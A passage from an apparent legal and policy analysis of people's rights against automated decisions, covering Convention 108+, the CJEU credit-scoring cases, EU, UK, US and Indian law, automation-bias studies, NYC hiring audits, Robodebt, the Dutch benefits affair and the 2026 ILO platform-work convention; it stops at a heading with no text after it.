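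The protocol containing these provisions is not in force. In May 2018 the Council of Europe's ministers urged governments to bring it into force within three years of its opening for signature, which came that October. The Dutch government's table of signatures and ratifications, *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, shows that fourteen states ratified within those three years, eleven in 2023, none in 2024 and two in 2025.

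Convention 108+ needs 38 ratifications to enter into force, and Moldova's, on 15 May 2026, was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Dutch table still showed 34 in mid-July, and the Council of Europe's monthly list, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), has no new ratifications in its September, October or November editions. The treaty was therefore apparently still four short in late November. The Council of Europe's *Work Programme for the Period 2026-2029* (2025) lists entry into force as its first objective but describes it as only partial, because the new text would bind only the states that had ratified it.

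Seven EU members have signed the treaty but not ratified it: Belgium, Czechia, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Any four of them could supply the remaining ratifications needed, but their residents would gain little because the GDPR already protects them. People elsewhere have more to gain, but Argentina, Mauritius and Uruguay are the only countries outside the Council of Europe that have ratified it. Brazil, China, India and the United States are not parties even to the original convention.

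### What "solely" means in court

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted these rights in two cases about credit. One of them, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, concerned a woman in much the same position as the loan applicant. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores a person by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they have. It told the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

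If the Court had accepted this argument, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency had the explanation but wouldn't have had to give it, because it had supposedly made no decision, and the lender that made the decision generally doesn't have the explanation. The Court instead treated the score itself as a decision, holding that the concept was broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the score affected people significantly because, according to the German court's findings, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

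An agency therefore comes under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. The Court also held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. A bank can argue that it needs an automated decision to enter into a contract with the applicant, but an agency that has no contract with her will usually need her consent or a law that authorises scoring. The German court doubted that Germany's scoring law met this requirement, and the CJEU left that question to the German court.

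The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 surely meets the test. It is much less clear whether a bank does if it follows the score in 70 cases out of 100 and its staff also look at bank statements and speak to applicants.

The later case, described in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), arose from a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit as insufficient, but the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not given her an adequate explanation. That ruling became final, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce it, and she was still seeking an explanation when the CJEU decided the case in February 2025.

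Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Article 22 does not mention one, and the phrase appears only in a recital, a part of the preamble that is not binding by itself. The CJEU found a genuine right to an explanation in a different article, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It reasoned that the main purpose of this information is to help people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

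The Court also said that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and an applicant gets 585. The lender might tell her that she has two missed payments on file and that she would have scored 605 with only one. She can then check whether she really missed both, but she still can't tell whether it is fair to count a missed payment so heavily.

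A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant should see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The ruling addresses the trade-secret problem, at least when the authority or court can compel the company to comply.

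### Laws that go further and laws that retreat

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so she has this right even if an employee signed it. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, apart from systems that detect fraud.

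But Article 86 gives her only a right to an explanation. It doesn't let her contest the decision or have a person review it, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. She will probably also have to wait for it, because it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems.

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets a consumer ask for an explanation, state their view and request a review by the lender whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing. This wording covers many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

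Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits solely automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, and keeps tighter restrictions mainly for sensitive data such as health records. People can still learn about the decision, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which should make it harder for organisations to avoid the rules with a token human signature. Little changes for the refused applicant, because a lender could already rely on the contract exception. The act matters more to organisations that had no contract, consent or special law to rely on.

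In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its digital omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi also criticised changes to the test for when an automated decision is necessary for a contract.

Member states had dropped the change from an early compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* reports that members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will now negotiate with the Parliament, so Article 22 could still change.

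The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but refused borrowers there have had a right to reasons since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them, whether a person or a computer decided. This design is simpler than Europe's because the right depends on the refusal, so there is no need to establish how much of the decision was automated.

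Colorado tried to extend something similar to other fields. Its 2024 AI act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. It would have given people notice, the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act to June 2026 and then turned to a narrower replacement, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to the rights Coloradans can use.

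California issued regulations under its privacy law, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. Those that use automated systems for significant decisions must give notice, answer requests for information and, with exceptions, let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. The final rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas early drafts also covered systems that helped employees decide. The rules cover lending decisions, but the privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy statute already covers, so many bank customers will not benefit.

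### What universal human rights law adds

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has more than 170 parties, including Germany, Brazil, India and the United States. China has signed but not ratified it. Article 17 protects people from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. Article 26 guarantees equality before the law and protection against discrimination, and Article 2 requires states to provide an effective remedy to anyone whose covenant rights they violate.

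In 1988 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted Article 17 to mean that people should be able to find out what personal data automatic files contain about them and why, and to have errors corrected.

These articles are most useful to an applicant who can show discrimination. If a scoring system lowers her score because of her ethnicity, her government should have laws that protect her and a procedure for redress. The articles help much less if the system has confused her with someone with the same name. That mistake is serious, but it may not violate the covenant, and the right to a remedy depends on a violation. The covenant also does not specify whether the lender must tell her about the system, what an explanation must contain, or whether a person must review the result.

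In its resolutions on privacy in the digital age, the UN Human Rights Council warns about profiling, scoring and automated decisions, and calls for safeguards and remedies. These resolutions are soft law, so a borrower can't sue a lender for ignoring one.

Courts can still block automated systems under a general right to privacy. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The court relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and found that the system was not transparent enough and too hard to check. SyRI only produced leads for investigators, so it would have been hard to challenge as a solely automated decision. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also requires its parties to provide remedies for some AI-related harms.

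### One refusal in three countries

Suppose the woman applies online, and the lender's system buys her score from a credit agency and refuses her because the score is too low. No employee sees the application. The table shows her rights under general data protection law in Germany, Brazil and India.

| Right | Germany | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be told about the system | Yes | Yes, if she asks | No |
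| To an explanation | Yes | Yes, subject to trade secrets | No |
| To give her view | Yes | Not expressly | No |
| To contest | Yes | Yes, by requesting a review | No, apart from correcting data |
| To human review | Yes | No | No |
| Not to be subject to a solely automated decision | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |

In Germany she can write to both the lender and the credit agency, and the GDPR normally gives them a month to answer. The lender must have a person review her case, and the agency must explain the score if the lender drew strongly on it. If either refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority for free and then go to court. This may take years. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The case then had to return to the German court.

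A Brazilian lender must review an automated decision if the loan applicant asks, but it may use software to do so. It must also describe its criteria and procedures. If it withholds them as trade secrets, the national data protection authority may choose to audit the system for discrimination. A separate law on credit records entitles the applicant to know the main elements of a risk analysis, but the lender may withhold business secrets.

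India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people no right against automated decisions. Once its main provisions apply (the government is phasing them in after issuing rules in November 2025), people will be able to ask for a summary of their data, correct mistakes and file a grievance. Organisations will also have to keep personal data complete and accurate if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. Loan applicants can get reasons for a refusal under lending rules rather than data law, as in the United States. The Reserve Bank of India has long told banks to give applicants the main reasons in writing.

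If an employee approved every refusal before the letter went out, the applicant's position in India would stay the same, but in Brazil she may lose the right to a review because the decision would no longer be solely automated. In Germany, the lender could argue that Article 22 no longer applies to it. She would still have a claim against the agency if the employee relied strongly on the score, and the credit directive should cover the rest.

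### Where the rights run out

EU regulators have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. An employee who approves 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and an applicant can't tell whether someone studied her file or just clicked a button. A regulator could look at how often employees overrule the system, but a low rate might mean either that the system is accurate or that nobody is really checking. Legislators can also require explanations and human review without knowing whether they help the people affected.

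Harm to groups is even harder to address with individual rights. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 20% of reliable borrowers in one district and 10% everywhere else. Each person it refuses may receive a truthful explanation about her income or the length of her credit history, but she can't see that her district's error rate is double without data on all the applicants and on who would have repaid. Germany forbids scores based only on address data, but a system can still reach a similar result through other data that vary by neighbourhood.

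Governments have also given themselves broad exceptions. Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions when a law authorises them, and the preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as examples. EU police forces come under a separate directive, and national security is outside the GDPR's scope. Convention 108+ allows necessary and proportionate exceptions for public safety and a state's important economic and financial interests, among other aims. India's government can exempt whole agencies from its data law on grounds such as security and public order. As a result, people may have weaker rights against a computer's decision to put them on a border watch list than against an automated refusal of a phone contract.

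When a company abroad makes the decision, the applicant may still have rights but no way to use them. The GDPR binds a foreign credit agency that targets people in the EU, but a German regulator can't enter its offices or easily collect a fine. Convention 108+ would help somewhat by requiring regulators in member states to cooperate and by entitling people to a regulator's assistance wherever they live. The GDPR can also protect people outside the EU. An applicant in Mumbai who borrows from a lender established in Germany has the same rights against that lender as an applicant in Berlin.

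AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, can make it hard to identify a decision. Suppose the applicant tells an agent to get her a loan. It considers 30 lenders, drops 25 because it predicts they would refuse her, and applies to the other five. The 25 lenders have decided nothing, and she may never learn that the agent ruled them out. She could perhaps extend the reasoning in SCHUFA to argue that the agent's provider made a decision about her, but in SCHUFA a bank received the score and relied on it, whereas none of these 25 lenders received anything. The provider would probably add that she consented by giving the instruction. Gig workers face a related problem, since an app may make hundreds of small choices about their jobs and pay that matter only in total. The 2026 labour convention on digital platform work deals with some of those choices, but only in that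 sector.

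## Whether explanations and human review help the people affected

Rights to human review and to an explanation help a refused applicant only if reviewers notice the computer's mistakes and applicants can act on the reasons they receive. Tests of both conditions have had results poor enough that a worldwide norm should not simply copy the existing rights.

### People who check a computer's work

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it persists with new AI tools, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

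Legislators adopted human review without much evidence that it worked. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some leave the final say to an official, and some require the official's role to be "meaningful". Green argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight any of these policies call for. Governments can avoid restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by giving an official a nominal role, and officials with real discretion often overrule the computer in the wrong cases. Green also worried that the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems.

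Later experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations over 1,526 rounds. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. With no AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time, whether its bias matched common American stereotypes or reversed them. The researchers had matched the candidates closely for quality, so following the AI did not mean passing over someone plainly better, and the result is stronger evidence about hidden discrimination than about obvious mistakes.

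In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could spot only by applying the task's written rules. An error in a benefits file may well be of that last kind, where the number is real but shouldn't count under the rules.

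Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They missed more errors than the other participants, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A cash bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

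Professionals also failed to stop discrimination in a European Commission experiment. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs for a loan or a job. Some worked alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Participants working alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

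Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the reviewers picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most reviewers would have earned more by following the advice. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. A reviewer can therefore be independent of the system and still treat applicants unfairly.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. It classed 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other as automation bias.

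A warning about bias may help too. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the system's possible ethnic bias. Their decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they worked alone, but the improvement over AI advice without the chart was marginal. The researchers also balanced the advice and generated the bias figures at random, so they didn't test whether a warning protects people from a system that is actually biased.

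Experts at work may also have less time than experts in a study. Green has said that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, *Green*).

### What people can do with an explanation

The CJEU said it could be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a "counterfactual explanation". Such an explanation is easy to produce and does not require looking inside the model, but *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that it is an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation.

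Suppose an applicant scores 585 when she needs 600, partly because her file includes a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. Deleting the debt would raise her score to 610, as would another €200 a month in income. If the lender mentions only the income, its explanation is true, but she never learns about the debt. The paper suggests letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. She could then ask for her score with no debts, and if it changed, she would learn that the lender has a debt on file for her.

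*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) adds that explanations can reveal results that conflict with common sense, such as a score that falls when income rises, but are not enough on their own to justify overturning a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people also need access to evidence, a forum to hear their challenge, clear standards and an effective remedy.

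Asking people whether they understood an explanation is a poor way to test the explanation. In *Information That Matters* (2024), researchers answered participants' own questions about an algorithmic decision system. Participants rated their understanding as high overall, but they meant different things by "high".

Many people never use a right to review. Figures specific to automated decisions are scarce, but American health insurance gives a rough idea, though not all of its refusals are automated. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the treatment refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2023, and that insurers reversed about 82% of those at least in part. Out of 1,000 refusals, roughly 100 changed on appeal and about 880 went unchallenged. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some of the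 880 would surely have won too.

### New York's published audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify applicants. It does not require them to explain each decision. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the software selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 0.7. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

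In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students pose as job seekers in autumn 2023. The students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers only software that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its software does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

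Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The software may be fair, or clients may have withheld unfavorable audits. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Gerchick et al. (2025) had found only 44 public reports by November 2024.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. That agency had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

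Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to go far beyond answering complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to research why it receives so few complaints.

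### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for benefit claimants who had under-reported their earnings. The computer took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits in the second half, the system would credit him with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. Officials had previously looked into such mismatches themselves, but under Robodebt claimants had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old.

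He could ask the department for a review and then appeal to a tribunal. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. An appeal by the department would have led to a more public ruling, but it did not appeal and carried on with the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with debts had little chance of hearing about this one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but concentrated on fairness and communication and did not resolve whether the debts were lawful.

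No safeguard required the government to settle whether the scheme was lawful before it sent the first letter, although its own lawyers had raised doubts in 2014. The scheme ended after Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Deanna Amato, which the government conceded in November 2019. A class action followed. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

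### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay whole years of childcare benefit, often over small paperwork mistakes. From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose which claims officials would examine, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the claims with high risk scores but, according to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, received no information about why a claim had scored high.

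Parents could object and go to court, but the authority withheld or blacked out documents. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court also accepted the authority's view that the law required repayment in full. Nobody had effectively tested the model for discrimination before officials used it, and the repayment rule made no allowance for small mistakes.

The affair came to light through people who could see many cases at once. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that many parents had the same story, and the national ombudsman reported on a group of them in 2017. Journalists and two members of parliament then pressed the authority for documents. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

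Both affairs are imperfect tests of safeguards for AI, because Robodebt used simple arithmetic and much of the Dutch harm came from people applying a harsh rule. In both, however, each person had to appeal separately against an error the authorities were making thousands of times.

### The reply from defenders of individual rights

Defenders of individual rights can fairly say that these failures involved weak enforcement or token review. In New York, most test complaints never reached the enforcement agency, and the Dutch officials had no explanation they could review. Experts who know the task seem less prone to automation bias than online workers. Individual cases also helped expose both public failures. Without a right to go to court, Amato could not have brought a test case. Many people also think that anyone who loses a loan or a benefit is owed a reason, even if it changes nothing.

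The reply is convincing about New York, where nobody has yet seen what strict enforcement would do. It is weaker against Gaudeul and colleagues' results, because their participants were professionals, had money at stake and knew about the bias. It doesn't explain Robodebt, where Carney's review was independent and correct but changed little for anyone else. Better individual review would not have helped other people without a duty to apply the ruling to similar cases.

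### Duties on operators, collective complaints and bans

A duty to test a system before use would probably have stopped Robodebt. Officials could have run the averaging method on old cases where they already knew people's fortnightly pay and counted the false debts it produced. Green proposed a broader version for government algorithms. An agency would have to justify using the system and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then review the proposal.

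Testing for discrimination is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as a fair result. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics, so a system could meet its provider's statistical measure of fairness and still break the law.

Audits after launch can detect harm to groups, such as a higher error rate in one district. New York's experience suggests that such audits need a public register, a minimum standard and a regulator that checks them.

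Collective complaints, such as the Robodebt class action, let one case help many people and spare most of them the work of appealing. However, they usually come after the harm has occurred, and they require funding for lawyers.

A ban on an automated practice requires neither human review nor explanations. Australia could have forbidden officials to raise a debt from averaged income alone and lost almost nothing of value. Banning automated credit scoring would be much harder to justify, because the bankers and recruiters who worked without AI in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment also discriminated.

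For most decisions, testing and audits should do more to prevent repeated errors than individual review. People still need individual rights so that someone notices the errors that tests miss.

### Wording choices for a norm

| Common wording | Possible alternative |
|---|---|
| Rights apply to decisions made "solely" by automated means | Rights apply wherever the system's output materially affects the decision, and an operator that claims an exemption must register its reasons |
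| A person may obtain "human review" | The reviewer must have the full file, enough time and the power to change the result, and must give reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for overruling it |
| The operator must give a "meaningful explanation" | The operator must also disclose the data it used and let the person test corrections |
| The operator must publish an audit | The operator must file the audit in a public register, and a regulator must check it against a minimum standard |
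| A person may "contest" a decision | If a challenge exposes a general fault, the operator must suspend the practice and correct similar cases |

Beck and colleagues found that people let more errors through when rejecting the AI's answer takes extra work. Requiring reviewers to give reasons for agreeing with the AI might therefore help them catch more errors, but the study did not test this remedy, and it would make every review slower.

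## The 2026 labour convention on digital platform work

People who drive, deliver or do online tasks through an app may become the first group to gain rights against automated decisions from a global treaty. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. Countries that ratify it must require platforms to tell workers about automated systems, explain some decisions in writing and review the most serious ones. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers* cites a World Bank estimate that between 154 million and 435 million people do such work.

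### How the ILO reached a text

Employers and workers negotiate alongside governments at the ILO. Each of its 187 member states sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the yearly International Labour Conference. Each delegate votes separately, and a convention needs two thirds of the votes cast to pass.

A meeting of experts on platform work ended without conclusions in 2022. In 2023, ILO staff found gaps in existing labour standards, particularly on algorithms, and the ILO's Governing Body put the subject on the agenda of the International Labour Conference. BIICL's *2025 International Labour Conference* (2025) describes the procedure, which takes two annual sessions. The staff sent a questionnaire in January 2024, received answers from 141 states and more than 300 employers' and workers' organisations, and proposed a text. The Conference first discussed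 it in June 2025. Revised drafts followed in August 2025 and March 2026, and the Conference held its second discussion in June 2026.

The first session had settled only about 15% of the text, according to Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, whose author advises a federation of Indian app drivers. That left two weeks for nearly everything else. De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side, reports in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the spokespersons for employers and workers settled the articles on responsible use, explanations, review and deactivation behind closed doors, with only the committee's chair present. Governments had little chance to put their views on record, although they are the ones who must ratify the convention. In *ILC114* (2026), its closing statement to the committee, the European Union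 supported the convention but deeply regretted how the negotiators had reached it.

Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* (2026), by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, gives 38 abstentions and describes the eight opponents as countries, but the votes were cast by delegates. The United States and New Zealand voted against. Britain and India abstained, as did government delegates from Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Paraguay. HRD's *Gig workers win landmark global labour protections in ILO treaty* lists Australia, Indonesia, Mexico and Spain among those in favour.

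The ILO had also planned a Recommendation, a non-binding text with more detailed guidance, but the committee ran out of time before discussing it. Labour Review expects it to return in two or three years. The delay matters because the March 2026 draft had moved several protections out of the convention and into the Recommendation. These included specific rules against automated systems that discriminate or damage workers' health, and against monitoring workers' private communications and union activity. Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026), written with two other groups, warned in May that the move would make these protections non-binding. The ILO has now adopted none of that wording, either in the convention or in a Recommendation.

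### What the convention requires

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers local work, such as driving, and online work, such as translation or labelling data. It applies to employees and the self-employed alike, which matters because most platforms treat their workers as independent contractors, whom much of ordinary labour law does not cover. The text does not mention artificial intelligence, but the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* confirms that the convention applies to AI systems that monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it.

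Article 13 requires a platform to tell workers and their representatives, before the workers start, that it uses automated systems to monitor, evaluate or make decisions about work, and how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work. The committee had agreed this article in 2025. It is the firmest of the four articles on automated systems and data, with no exception for the self-employed and no requirement that workers request the information.

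Article 14 requires states to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly and in line with fundamental rights at work. Those rights include freedom to join a union, collective bargaining, freedom from discrimination, and a safe workplace. De Stefano reads this as a duty to build labour rights into a system from the start, much as data protection law requires companies to design for privacy. This is a generous reading of a single vague sentence, but a government could legislate on that basis.

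Article 15 gives workers the right to ask for a written explanation when an automated system generates a significant decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", if an automated decision withholds money they are due, suspends or closes their account, or ends their contract. The platform must respond without unreasonable delay and with "appropriate human involvement".

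Article 16 limits what platforms may do with workers' personal data. They must process it for the purpose for which they collected it. Workers can ask to see it, correct it or have it erased, subject to laws on keeping records.

### What the negotiators traded away

The table compares the adopted text with earlier drafts and with what Privacy International and its allies requested in May 2026.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | What campaigners requested | Adopted text |
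|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | In writing, for any decision that affects working conditions or access to work | A personal explanation with the main factors and their values, sent automatically at deactivation | In writing, on request, for significant adverse decisions |
| Review | Review by a human being | Human review of any decision that affects working conditions or access to work, with a right to reverse it | "Review", with "appropriate human involvement", for non-payment, suspension, deactivation and termination |
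| Use of automated systems | Platforms must not infringe fundamental rights at work | Explicit protection from discrimination and harm to health | States take appropriate measures to ensure responsible use |
| Deactivation | No "discriminatory or otherwise unjustified grounds" | Notice beforehand, and a pause until any review ends | No "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds" |
| Outside checks | Some oversight by public authorities, in the draft Recommendation | A public register of systems and independent audits | None specific to automated systems |
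| Workers' data | General safeguards | A right of access | Rights to request access, correction and erasure |

Campaigners got what they wanted on access to data but little else. Unions also got less than they asked for. Their international confederation, ITUC (2025), had requested a right to appeal with a reasoned reply, talks with unions over automated systems, and access for public authorities to platforms' source code. The convention protects collective bargaining in general, which unions could use to negotiate about algorithms, but it doesn't name algorithms as a subject for bargaining.

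The largest concession was dropping the phrase "review conducted by a human being". De Stefano argues that Article 15 still requires a person to reconsider the decision, since a computer that used the same data and logic again would not be reviewing it. This reading is sensible, and the sentence on human involvement supports it. But the negotiators removed the clearer wording, so a government could decide that a platform complies if an employee supervises the software that handles reviews, without opening any worker's file. The private talks also left little record of what the two sides meant.

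Article 14 is weaker than the earlier draft, which required governments to enforce a definite prohibition. Each government can now decide for itself what responsible use involves. Labour Review argues that the change shifted responsibility from platforms to governments, but the earlier draft also put the duty on governments, as every ILO convention does.

### A driver loses his account

Suppose a driver works through a ride-hailing app in a country that has ratified the convention and passed a law to apply it. One morning he can't log in and sees a message that the company has closed his account for suspicious activity. The company's system wrongly classified his trips as fake because he drives the same customer along the same route every day.

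He can write to the platform and request a written explanation, a review, and a copy of his data. If the explanation is adequate, it will mention the repeated route, and he can send proof that the customer exists. He can also ask his union what the company disclosed about its fraud system under Article 13. If the company refuses to help, Article 21 requires his government to provide an accessible way to resolve the dispute and an effective remedy, perhaps through a labour court.

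Article 24 requires each state to apply the convention to platforms that operate on its territory and workers who work there, even if the company has its headquarters in the United States, which voted against the convention. An online translator is less secure because Article 19 provides only that the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern her terms, taking into account the contract, which the platform usually writes.

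The driver can't be sure that a person will read his reply, and he has no right to keep working during the review. If he earns $30 a day, six days a week, he loses $540 over a three-week review even if he wins, unless national law provides compensation. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work is much stricter here because it requires a human to make the initial decision to close an account.

The platform could argue in its defence that the system did not "generate" the decision, because an employee approved the closure. The convention avoids the word "solely", which has caused much trouble in data protection law, but "generated" leaves room for a similar argument. The platform could also offer its contractors a less detailed explanation than employees would get, on the ground that states may take a worker's employment status into account.

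Even a careful review might not restore the account. Labour Review says that Article 17 requires platforms to justify a deactivation, but the article prohibits only discriminatory or unlawful grounds. De Stefano argues that "unlawful" includes arbitrary closures that breach a general legal principle such as good faith. That would help the driver in many countries, but less in those like England, where contract law has no general duty of good faith. Under the draft's word, "unjustified", the driver could have argued simply that the company had its facts wrong.

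Now suppose the system leaves his account open but sends him half as many trips. He can request an explanation, but the right to a review doesn't clearly cover him. De Stefano suggests that "suspension" in Article 17 could include quietly downgrading a worker. The ITUC had asked for the word "restriction" in that article to cover such cases, but the adopted text doesn't contain it.

### Exclusions, trade secrets and the slow start

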